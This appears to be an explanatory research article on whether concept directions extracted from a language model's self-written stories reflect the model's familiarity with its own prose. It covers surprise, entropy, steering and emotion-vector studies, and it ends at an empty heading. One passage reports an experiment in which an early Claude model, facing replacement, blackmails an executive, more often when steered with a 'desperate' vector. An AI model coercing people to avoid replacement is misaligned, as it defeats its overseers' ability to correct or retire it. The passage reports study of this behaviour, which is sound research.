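# Probing a language model with text it wrote itself

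## How a concept direction is extracted and who writes the texts

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token it reads, every layer of the model computes a long vector of numbers called an activation. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, look for patterns in the activations that represent concepts such as sadness, honesty or rudeness. A common way to find such a pattern is to run texts with the concept and texts without it through the model and compare the activations. The model under study often writes these texts itself, because language models write quickly and cheaply.

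For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion. One of the stories for "sad" follows a coach who can keep eighteen players and has to turn away the nineteenth. The researchers then "fed these stories back through the model" (Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, 2026) and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations over the sad stories and, after a subtraction, used the result as the model's "sad" vector.

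That vector may be Claude's concept of sadness, which the model uses whenever sadness affects what it writes next. But Claude was reading its own prose, which may be easier for it to predict than anyone else's, and the vector may also partly reflect that. Most of the direct evidence on this question dates from 2026 and covers only a few models and a few concepts, mostly emotions.

### From texts to a direction

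A stimulus is a text that a researcher feeds to a model in order to record its activations. A contrastive set is a collection of stimuli in groups that should differ only in the concept. The standard recipe takes the mean activation of each group and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Here $\mu_{+}$ is the mean over the texts with the concept, $\mu_{-}$ the mean over the texts without it, and $v$ the direction.

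Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. Suppose two sad stories give the activations (5, 4) and (7, 6), and two calm stories give (1, 1) and (3, 3). The means are (6, 5) and (2, 2), and the direction is their difference, (4, 3), which has length 5.

A probe reads a property off activations. The simplest kind measures how far an activation $a$ reaches along the direction, a formula that Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, use to predict a chatbot's personality:

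$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The mean of the sad stories scores 7.8 and the mean of the calm ones 2.8. A new text at (6, 2) scores (24 + 6)/5 = 6, which is nearer the sad stories. A text at (3, 6) also scores (12 + 18)/5 = 6. If the first coordinate tracks sadness and the second tracks something else, such as how predictable the prose is, then the text at (3, 6) is no sadder than one of the calm stories, but the probe still groups it with the sad ones. Subtracting the means keeps every average difference between the two sets of texts, including unwanted ones. Karny and colleagues found a mild case of this in their own probes, where short descriptions of a chatbot's personality got larger scores than long ones with the same meaning.

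To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of $v$ to its activations while it runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and checks whether the output changes as expected. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the calm mean (2, 2) moves to (4, 3.5). If the model's prose then turns gloomy, the direction has something to do with sadness, which a probe score alone can't establish. But this doesn't show that the direction represents only sadness, because adding $v$ changes the second coordinate as well as the first.

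Sofroniew and colleagues worked with 171 emotions, so "sad" had no single opposite to subtract, and they subtracted the mean over all the emotions instead. With two groups of equal size, both methods give the same direction. The sad mean minus the overall mean is (2, 1.5), which is half of (4, 3). They also ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the directions along which the activations varied most, and removed enough of these from the emotion vectors to account for half the variance in the neutral activations. This reduced token-to-token noise, and their qualitative findings held without it. They think some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

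The choice of layer also matters. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the emotion vectors of a 24-layer model at four depths. The vectors for different emotions were nearly parallel at layers 6 and 24, with average cosine similarities of 0.96 and 0.93 (1 means the same direction), but the average was 0.36 at layer 12. Most studies therefore take their activations from the middle of the model or somewhat above it.

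### Who writes the texts

The practice of treating this as an experiment with a stimulus owes much to *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), whose procedure is modelled on brain imaging. Its three steps are designing a stimulus and a task, collecting the neural activity, and fitting a linear model. For a concept such as happiness, the researchers placed each stimulus in a template that told the model to consider the amount of happiness in it, and recorded the activation at the last token. Their linear model was usually the main axis of variation among differences between pairs of activations, which is closely related to the difference of means. They found that even stimuli from the model itself worked, and saw an advantage in avoiding human annotators' bias, which matters to anyone who hopes to find concepts that go beyond human ones.

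Zou and colleagues also compared three sets of texts for extracting a truthfulness direction. They used each direction to pick the true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, accuracy was 56.8 percent with fifty questions from a science exam benchmark, 60.6 percent with five examples written by the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat model, and 60.7 percent with six existing examples that had false answers from that same model. They took the similar results as a sign that the models have one consistent concept of truth.

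Moving from the exam questions to the five model-written examples raised accuracy by 3.5 points for the 13-billion-parameter model, which had written them, and by 3.9 points for both the smaller and the larger model. The model that wrote the examples therefore gained no more from them than the other two did. This is weak evidence about self-written text, because the three models belong to one family and quiz accuracy is a poor measure of what else a direction contains.

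Researchers paid little attention to who wrote the texts after that. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 130 papers and defined the extraction step as a function of a model and a set of strings, each with a positive, negative, neutral or unknown relation to the concept, with no input for who wrote the strings.

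One of two common ways to use a model's own writing is the story method. Sofroniew and colleagues give the model a topic and an emotion, ask for several different stories, and forbid the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so that the feeling has to come through in behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and setting. With 100 topics, 171 emotions and twelve stories for each combination, the design yields 205,200 stories. The model then reads each story without the request that produced it. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), only the story text goes in, without the markers that normally tell a chat model whose turn it is, and the average runs from token 50 to the end. Sofroniew and colleagues also start at the 50th token, because the emotion should be apparent by then.

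The other way starts from opposite system prompts, a system prompt being the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, follow an earlier framework by Chen and colleagues, who gave the resulting directions the name persona vectors. The procedure runs as follows:

1. For a trait such as impoliteness, write five instructions that demand it and five that demand the opposite.
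2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have a different model, here GPT-4.1-mini, grade each answer from 0 to 100, and keep it only if it scores at least 50 both for showing the trait and for coherence.
4. Run the prompts and answers through the model and average the activations over the tokens of each answer.
5. Subtract the mean of one group of answers from the mean of the other.

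The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure can start from just a plain-language description of the trait, which partly explains its appeal. However, the model being probed may write only part of the text. When Karny and colleagues applied the procedure to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the instructions and the 40 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did the grading. Llama wrote only the 400 answers, which are the text whose activations are used.

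The two methods differ in what comes before the text when the researcher records the activations. Karny and colleagues saved them while Llama was producing its answers, with the system prompt in place. The story method records them without the request that prompted the story. Only this difference in the preceding text can make the activations from writing differ from those from rereading, because a standard language model computes the same activation for a token whether it has just sampled that token or is reading it, as long as everything before it is identical. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* compared activations from writing and reading, but the written texts were the model's own stories and the read ones were ready-made passages. The two sets also differed in the number of texts per emotion (ten against three) and in where the activations were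 measured (the midpoint against the last token). Any of these could explain a difference between the two sets of activations.

Other researchers have one model read what a different model wrote, often for convenience. The original Claude stories are not public, so *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones and fed them to a base version of Google's Gemma, which lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read 2,875 stories by Claude Opus 4.5, 125 for each of 23 emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) studied the effect of the writer by having Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then having each model read both collections.

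Human-written texts are harder to control. Commissioning twelve stories on one topic for every emotion would be too expensive, so researchers have to use existing text. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that human raters labeled by emotion, once in full and once without the comments that contain an emotion word or a synonym. Model-written text doesn't always follow its prompt, though. The same paper started with 1,300 texts that an independent replication had generated with the Claude study's prompts, and had to discard 493, almost all because they named an emotion.

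### Surprise, perplexity and output entropy

Whether a text is predictable to a model is something one can measure. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprise of the token that does come is the negative logarithm of its probability, $S = -\log p$, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over a text. Output entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token before that token arrives, summed over all candidates:

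$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Suppose a model's context contains a request for a story about a worried woman, followed by the three tokens "Her chest tightened". The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Candidates just before it | Surprise of the token (nats) | Output entropy just before it (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her | "Her" 1/2, "She" 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| chest | "hands" 3/4, "chest" 1/4 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
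| tightened | eight verbs at 1/8 each | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The average surprise is 1.39 nats, which gives a perplexity of 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely tokens at every step. The average output entropy is 1.11 nats. At "chest", the surprise is more than twice the entropy, which is low because the model gave "hands" a fairly high probability. "Tightened" has the highest surprise of the three tokens, but its surprise equals the entropy at that step.

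If the model had sampled the second token itself, it would have written "hands" three times out of four, at a surprise of 0.29, and "chest" once in four, at 1.39. The average surprise would be 0.56, which equals the output entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) note in *From Simulation to Enaction* that, in general, when a model reads text it sampled in the same context, the expected surprise of each token equals the entropy before it. A model's own text can therefore contain surprising tokens, but on average no more than the model's uncertainty predicts.

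### The same words in another context

In the strict sense, text is on-policy when the model sampled it in the same context where it now reads it. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of how models reason, uses a looser definition, under which text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from what comes before. Even under that definition, a sentence from a different context counts as off-policy, as does one that a person wrote by hand.

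So a model's own story can stop being on-policy when the prompt is removed, even if its words stay the same. Without the request for a story about a worried woman, "Her chest tightened" becomes the opening of a document that could be about anything. Suppose the probability of "Her" falls from 1/2 to 1/50 and that of "chest" from 1/4 to 1/20, while "tightened" stays at 1/8 because the two words before it already narrow down what could come next. The perplexity of the three words then rises from 4 to 20.

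The gap should shrink as the story gets longer and provides more context, so starting the average at token 50 also helps reduce it. But the gap may not close completely. An instruction never to write "sad" shifts probability from that word to phrases about hollow chests and trembling hands. Without the instruction, "sad" presumably becomes likely again, even at the end of the story.

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested something close to this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They took the first few words of the model's answer to a specific prompt, such as "Haggis is" after a request to describe haggis, placed them after either that prompt or a vague one, "Think of a food", and let the model continue. According to their figure, output entropy over the continuation was higher after the vague prompt in all eight subject areas. They state the reverse in one sentence of the text, but the section's heading and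 argument agree with the figure. In the base model the pattern was reversed, perhaps because a definite topic narrows what can follow a vague request.

A change of role has a similar effect. When the same Llama model wrote text under one of eight personas and read it under the same or a different one, its output entropy was lowest when the two personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant. This complicates the opposite-prompt procedure, because an answer written as a villain can be on-policy, with its system prompt still in place, and still come less naturally to the model than an answer written as the default assistant.

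### Three positions

Familiarity here means any way in which a model processes text differently because the text resembles what the model would write. Low surprise is one form of it. Researchers and critics can take three positions on what a direction extracted from self-written text represents.

One interpretation is that the direction represents the model's own concept of an emotion, because the model's stories show what it associates with that emotion, and the direction also works on texts from other sources and in steering.

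Another possibility is that the model's familiarity with its own writing distorts the direction, since Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models with assistant training process their own writing differently, with lower output entropy than on other models' text.

The remaining position is that the direction tells us more about the texts than about the model that reads them. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* describes what it found in Gemma in these terms, as "emotion as Claude renders it in fiction".

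## The case for texts the model wrote itself

A researcher who wants to know how a model represents sadness can collect sad texts written by people or ask the model to write some. The argument for asking the model is that the researcher wants to find the model's concept of sadness rather than a human reader's. When the model writes a sad story on request, it fills the story with what it associates with sadness, so reading that story should activate its concept of sadness more reliably than reading other texts.

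Sofroniew and colleagues give a similar reason for having Claude write the stories used for their 171 emotion vectors. Such stories come with labels, show the emotion clearly, and contain "what the model views as being related to the emotion". Their work only requires that Claude's stories activate the right concepts well enough, which their experiments test. The experiments don't test whether another writer's stories would have done better.

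### Where the model's concept may differ from ours

The best evidence that a system's own output can contain concepts missing from human examples comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Some of its ideas may therefore not appear in any human game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero's own play.

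AlphaZero picks its moves by searching through possible continuations with the help of a neural network. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that this search ranked best and compared it with weaker lines from the same search. They then looked for a sparse vector $v$, meaning one with most of its coordinates at zero, that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

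Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activation at step $t$ of the best line, $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same step of a weaker line, and $T$ is the length of the line. The inequality requires the best line to contain at least as much of the concept as the weaker one at every step. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Both lines come from AlphaZero's search, so a difference between human and machine styles of play can't affect $v$.

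The researchers kept a vector they found this way only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn its concept from examples, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also wanted concepts that human games lack, so they first checked whether AlphaZero's games contain any. They fed the network 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games, and computed the rank of each set of activations. The rank is the number of independent directions that the activations span, which they treat as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

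At layer 19, just before the network splits into one part that evaluates positions and another that picks moves, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In the part that picks moves, it was 6,771 and 6,544. Before the network processed them, the positions had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so AlphaZero's games weren't simply more varied.

The higher rank could mean that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't, or that the network represents positions from its own games in finer detail because it trained on games like them. Testing a second network, trained on human games, on the same two collections would help separate these explanations. If its activations also had the higher rank on AlphaZero's games, the difference would probably lie in the games, whereas a higher rank on the human games would make familiarity from training the better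 explanation. Schut and colleagues had only one network. Their final filter has the same ambiguity, because it keeps a concept when activations from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept's vector better than activations from human games do.

Four chess grandmasters provided one check from outside the network. They tried to solve puzzles built on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Four players are very few, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and nobody practised on unrelated puzzles for comparison. Still, the players probably couldn't have learned much from puzzles built on a vector that only recorded which positions were familiar to AlphaZero.

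The chess study also gives a reason to use self-produced examples that is unrelated to new concepts. The researchers tested whether a concept's examples taught the earlier version of AlphaZero more than arbitrary positions did. They took the arbitrary positions from AlphaZero's games too, partly because human games are further from what the network trained on, and that difference might confuse the result. The same concern applies to a language model. If familiar prose can add something unwanted to a direction, so can unfamiliar prose, and switching to human-written stories could replace one distortion with another.

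Emotions are a weaker case than chess for the idea that a system has concepts of its own. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude's emotion representations come largely from training on human writing, so texts by people should activate them as well. But the boundaries of an emotion in the model may differ from those used by the people who label texts. When the researchers sorted the emotion vectors into ten clusters, "proud" was grouped with "greedy", "smug", "spiteful" and "vengeful", while "happy" and "fulfilled" were placed elsewhere. In one of Claude's stories for "proud", the narrator learns that some old paintings may be worth six figures and already pictures a sceptical brother's face at Thanksgiving.

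Human texts about pride might contain fewer people like this narrator, so a researcher who used them could miss part of what Claude associates with the word. However, the clusters come from the stories, so they can't show whether gloating belongs to the concept Claude uses everywhere or only to the way it writes fiction about pride.

### What a request for an emotion brings out

A model that has to write about a nervous person will make the nervousness obvious, but the obvious signs of an emotion are only part of what the model has learned about it. Sofroniew and colleagues print sixty randomly chosen stories, five for each of twelve emotions, which give some idea of Claude's range. The prompt called for diverse stories that don't reuse the same turns of phrase. In four of the sixty, somebody wipes their hands or palms on their jeans (two are for "nervous", one for "guilty" and one for "desperate"),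 and eight have a character named Marcus.

Marcus probably does little harm. He appears under seven of the twelve emotions, so subtracting the mean over all emotions should remove most of his contribution. The jeans are a bigger problem because they appear with a few tense emotions but not in the calm and happy stories, and the subtraction doesn't remove that kind of difference. Averaging doesn't remove it either, because each vector's 1,200 stories are enough to make any single plot negligible, but not a stock gesture that recurs across stories.

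The sweaty palms in the stories reflect the prompt as well as Claude's associations with nervousness, which the stories were meant to reveal. A writer who has to convey an emotion without naming it will mention trembling hands more often than someone who says in passing that they have a job interview tomorrow. Banning the word also doesn't guarantee that a story conveys the emotion without relying on words associated with it. *World Properties without World Models* points to a story for "desperate" whose hero faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, all of which people often write about alongside desperation.

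The researchers read ten randomly chosen stories for each of thirty emotions and confirmed that the intended emotion was present. This addresses the concern that stories might lack it, but can't show that they cover the emotion's whole range. Showing that requires the vectors to work on text that looks nothing like the stories.

### Writing a concept and recognising it

The argument for self-written text also relies on the assumption that a model uses the same representation to write about an emotion and to recognise it in a text. Sofroniew and colleagues note that some earlier studies looked for representations that drive emotional expression in a model's output, while others looked at how models represent the emotion in what they read. These two kinds of representation could be different directions.

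At every token, whether it is reading or writing, a language model both interprets the text so far and prepares what comes next. The researchers found that early layers mostly do the first and later layers mostly do the second. In early layers the vectors follow the literal emotional tone of the words, so "not feeling happy" looks much like "feeling happy". In later layers they follow the emotion relevant to the upcoming text. For this reason, most of the study's results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

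To separate the two jobs, they wrote eight messages in which the user feels one thing and a good reply would express another. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure it's nothing. They measured all the vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match. Then they had Claude write the first twenty tokens of its reply. The scores over those tokens had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores at the colon, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the end of the user's message.

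So vectors that come from reading stories also pick up what Claude is about to write, which supports the assumption. But the evidence is limited. The test used only eight messages, the colon is closer to the reply than the end of the user's message is, and the researchers predicted the vectors' scores on the reply, not a reader's judgement of its tone.

In a further experiment, the researchers had a model write dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had an assigned emotion. They then extracted separate vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and for the emotion of the other party. The vector for a speaker's own anger was nearly the same whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and it resembled the vector from the anger stories. The vector for the other party's anger was almost perpendicular to the vector for the speaker's anger. Claude therefore has at least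 two representations of anger, and the stories yield only one of them. This would presumably also be true of stories written by a person, because the representation depends on whose anger the text is about at that moment.

The researchers also presented the original stories as if the assistant were telling them in answer to a user's request, and the resulting vectors were highly similar to the old ones. A request makes a story easier to predict, so if predictability contributed a lot to the vectors, this change might have shifted them noticeably. But the researchers didn't measure surprise in either setting, so nobody knows how much it changed, and Claude was reading its own words in both settings.

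Their own worry about the stories is the opposite of the worry about familiarity. In their discussion they call the stories "off-policy" and suggest that this may partly explain why the vectors apply equally to every character, including the assistant. On this view, the stories are too unlike what Claude normally writes, and better stimuli would be closer to it.

### Tests on text Claude did not write

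The researchers found that activation along the first version of their vectors sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to emotion, so they used the neutral dialogues to clean the vectors up. A later section discusses whether this also removes familiarity. The researchers then looked at where in the stories the cleaned vectors were most active, and found peaks at the passages that express the emotion or let a reader infer it. A confound that affected the whole text evenly would not produce such peaks. They take this as a sign that the vectors mainly represent the emotion, though they add that the vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds".

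Next they ran the vectors over a large set of documents from Common Corpus, parts of The Pile, and two collections of conversations with AI assistants. The passages with the highest scores for an emotion illustrated that emotion. People wrote much of this text, and none of it comes from the story prompt, so the vectors can't depend entirely on the quirks of Claude's fiction.

Another probe from the same study failed this test, which shows that passing it is informative. To find out whether Claude keeps track of a character's emotion even when it isn't relevant to what the character is saying, the researchers generated dialogues in which characters show, hide or don't mention what they feel. They then trained a probe to pick the right emotion out of fifteen. On dialogues held back from training, it was right between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared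 with under 7 percent for guessing. On natural documents, its scores were very low throughout, and the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. The probe had probably learned patterns peculiar to the generated dialogues. Good accuracy on more text from the same source is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a concept. The evidence for the story vectors is stronger because they also passed the test on natural documents.

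The document test looks at the highest-scoring passages, which show what a vector responds to most strongly. But it doesn't show which expressions of sadness the vector misses, or whether text in Claude's style scores higher or lower than equally sad text by a person.

The most careful test varies only the dose in a user's message, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Sofroniew and colleagues found that as the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before Claude's reply and the "calm" vector becomes less active. The message has no emotional words, mentions no physical signs of fear such as trembling hands, and keeps the same style at every dose, so none of these can explain the change. In a second version, the user cheerfully reports that the pain is gone and asks for more. At the digit that separates 1,000 from 8,000 milligrams,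 early layers showed no clear difference, but in late layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, despite the cheerful tone.

This is strong evidence that the vectors depend on what a situation means. It is less decisive about whether they also reflect surprise, because an enormous dose is also unexpected, so a vector that contained some surprise could rise with the dose too. Testing a number that is unusual but harmless would help separate the two.

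### Steering

A vector can track an emotion even if the model doesn't use it, so Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether their vectors change what Claude does. They listed 64 activities, asked Claude to choose between every pair, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The researchers then correlated each emotion vector's activation on the activities' descriptions with the activities' scores. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

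To test steering, they split the activities in half, added an emotion vector while Claude read the descriptions in one half, and had it choose again. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. They repeated this with 35 vectors. The better a vector had matched Claude's preferences before steering, the more it changed them when added, with a correlation of 0.85.

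This result shows that the vectors influence Claude's choices, but it is less clear how much it shows about particular emotions. The researchers had Claude rate each emotion word for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, and these ratings correlated at 0.76 with how well each vector matched preferences. So the test may mostly show that the vectors encode pleasantness, which a much cruder set of stories could probably have captured too.

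The strength of the steering is another reason for caution. The researchers added each vector at half the typical length of the model's activations. In a separate test at that strength, they asked Claude to describe what it's like to defraud elderly people, and under the "blissful" vector it wrote about making someone's day brighter. Some of the change in preferences may therefore come from Claude losing track of what the activity was.

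The researchers also tested whether the vectors contained pieces of the stories themselves. They steered Claude with twelve of the vectors while it answered the question "What just happened?". If the vectors contained plot material, Claude might have reported a layoff or a lost engagement ring. Each time, it replied that it had no information about any event, occasionally in a tone that suited the emotion, so the vectors probably don't contain plot material. The same test can't detect familiarity, because familiarity wouldn't give Claude an event to report.

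Their experiments on blackmail provide better evidence that the vectors distinguish one emotion from another. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the scenario they examined most closely, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector at a tenth of the strength used for the preferences raised the rate to 72 percent, and adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. "Happy" and "sad" both made blackmail rarer, so pleasantness alone can't explain the pattern. What the "desperate" and "calm" vectors have in common can't explain it either, because adding the same thing twice would not produce opposite effects. If familiarity plays a part, Claude's desperate stories and its calm ones must differ in how familiar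 they are to it.

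## The case that familiarity distorts the result

The case against self-written text starts from the claims that a language model predicts its own writing more easily than other text and that its activations reflect how predictable a text is. If both claims hold, the mean activation over Claude's sad stories depends on how easily Claude predicts its own prose as well as on what the stories are about, and a direction computed from that mean may too. There is good evidence for both claims but much less for the conclusion.

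### How well a model predicts its own text

Part of the first claim is a mathematical fact. Suppose a writer draws the next token at random from the probabilities $q$, and a reader expects it with the probabilities $p$. The reader's expected surprise can't be lower than the writer's own uncertainty:

$$-\sum_v q_v \log p_v \;\ge\; -\sum_v q_v \log q_v$$

The two sides are equal only if the reader's probabilities match the writer's. So on average, no other model can predict a text better than the model that sampled it, as long as both see the same context. But a model may still predict someone else's text better than its own. In the earlier example, the model's average surprisal was 0.56 nats for its own choices between "hands" and "chest", but it would be only 0.29 nats for a writer who always put "hands".

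A model's own text is usually easier for it to predict. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, had this small chat model from Meta summarise news articles, then divided its perplexity on its own summary by its perplexity on another writer's summary of the same article. The table gives the median ratio for two collections of articles. A ratio below 1 means the model's own summary was more predictable to it.

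| Other writer | CNN and Daily Mail articles | BBC articles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Claude 2 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 1.1 | 0.85 |

The model's own summaries were much more predictable to it than human ones in one collection but only slightly more so in the other, where its summary was more predictable in 54 percent of pairs. The difference was very large when the model continued passages from Reddit, the EU's AI Act and similar sources, with a ratio of 0.11 to the real continuation. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, summaries by two related models were slightly more predictable to the model than its own.

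Asvin G. and Lindsey measured output entropy instead of surprise. They had five models answer the same open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work, and had each model read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest output entropy on its own answers. A general difference between the models' writing can't explain this pattern, because if one model's prose were easier to follow, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

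The effect depends on model size. It was almost absent at 2 billion parameters but was 0.1 to 0.4 nats at 70 billion. A study of small models could therefore miss a distortion that exists in large ones.

The effect also depends on training. It grew over successive training stages of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish versions from these stages. Some of the effect was already present after supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and preference training, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This surprised Asvin G. and Lindsey because neither method requires the model to learn from text it has just written. They suggest that assistant training makes the model more confident in the assistant's role, so it writes less surprising tokens, and that reading those tokens makes it more confident still.

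### How surprise appears in the activations

To look for a representation of surprise in Llama-3.1-70B, Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted its activations into bins by how surprising the token just read was, then averaged each bin. The averages lay in order along a curve, whereas they would have differed only by chance if the activations carried no information about surprise. Seven related quantities, including output entropy and running averages of surprise, also gave ordered curves.

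*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) supports the same claim with a different measurement. A linear regression on the model's activations predicted the average log probability of the text so far with moderately high accuracy, even when it used only the last token's activations. This average is the negative logarithm of perplexity. Unlike the surprise of a single token, it describes a whole passage, so it is more likely to remain detectable when a researcher averages activations over a story.

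To test whether surprise affects what the model does next, Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, appended one token, and recorded how much the output entropy changed. They repeated this with tokens from the most to the least probable. With $H$ for the entropy before the token, $S$ for the token's surprise and $\Delta H$ for the change in entropy, they fitted the equation

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

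The fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than the model expected. In the earlier example, it's about 1.5 for "chest" and −0.5 for "hands". The coefficient $a$, the sensitivity to this excess, was similar when the chat model was about to answer a user, when it read web text, and when the base model read web text.

The constant $\beta$ is the change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. It was close to zero for web text in both models, but strongly negative in the chat. When the model writes as the assistant, its uncertainty falls even when the text is no more predictable than expected.

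They then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations in layers 0 to 39. The vector was half the difference between a surprise bin's average activations and the overall average. Steering toward the low-surprise bins lowered the output entropy, and steering toward the high-surprise bins raised it. In a similar test, steering toward bins for output entropy, which ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats, changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. The model therefore seems to use its representation of surprise but to make little use of its representation of entropy, even though a researcher can read it.

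If a concept direction, such as one for "sad", contains some of the surprise direction, steering with it could change how certain the model's predictions are as well as how gloomy its text sounds. Researchers could check for this by measuring output entropy while they steer.

Because chats and web text differ, the two ways of using a model's writing also carry different risks. In the story method, the model reads its prose as a bare document, so the extra fall in entropy that comes with the assistant's role probably has little effect. In the opposite-prompt procedure, researchers record the activations while the model answers a user, which is where the effect is strongest. But when Sofroniew and colleagues presented their stories as the assistant's own words, they got nearly the same emotion vectors, so the chat format may not alter such vectors much.

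### When the writer changes

If a concept direction contained a surprise component, researchers could at least look for it and remove it. Another result from Asvin G. and Lindsey points to a harder problem, because the direction that represents surprise seems to depend on who wrote the text the model is reading.

At layer 21 of the 80-layer model, the directions of the chat model's curves on web text were similar to those of the base model's curves on the same text, with cosines between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. The exception was the uncertainty about the token just read, at 0.07. When the chat model's curves came from its own answers instead, all eight cosines with the base model's web-text directions were negative, between −0.06 and −0.38. A surprise probe built from the base model's web text would therefore do badly on the chat model's own answers, and might even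 rank them in the wrong order.

The curves kept most of their shape, though. A measure that ignores a curve's orientation and compares only the arrangement of its points gave at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities, where 1 is a perfect match. The model appears to represent surprise on its own answers in much the same way, but in a different part of the activation space.

Those figures can't show that authorship is the cause, because a chat answer differs from a web page in format and subject as well as in its writer. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore ran a control that kept the chat format and changed only who wrote the assistant's turns. The representations of entropy and surprise from turns the model didn't write were nearly orthogonal to those from its own turns (cosines close to zero).

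This is the best evidence that authorship changes a model's activations in a way that adding or subtracting a constant can't correct. But the substitute writer had only 3 billion parameters, while the reader had 70 billion. A model that small writes worse answers in a different style, and either difference could rotate the directions even if authorship had no effect. A substitute of similar size and ability would have been a better test.

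Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors, which come from stories Claude wrote, also pick out fitting passages in documents that people wrote. A sadness direction that rotated as far as the surprise direction does would barely respond to sad text by anyone else, so the emotion directions can't rotate that far, at least when Claude reads its stories as bare text. A smaller rotation would be compatible with their results.

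### The same words after another prompt

How familiar a text is to a model depends on the context as well as the words. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiment with openings such as "Haggis is", the chat model had written every opening itself, but its output entropy was higher when the opening followed a vague request such as "Think of a food".

Researchers traced the effect to a choice of topic that the chat model makes before it writes anything. When they gave it each vague request fifty times, its responses covered a much narrower range of topics than the base model's did. The food it will name as its favourite is therefore already partly decided when the user's message ends. If that food isn't haggis, an opening about haggis conflicts with the choice.

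Claude likewise has no plan for a story that it reads without the request. The style is still familiar, including the stock gestures, the sentence rhythms and perhaps the name Marcus. The story method therefore probably involves less familiarity than the phrase "the model reading its own text" suggests. Asvin G. and Lindsey list style as one of several ways a model might recognise its text, but they didn't measure how much familiarity remains in such a case.

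### Whether familiarity is just predictability

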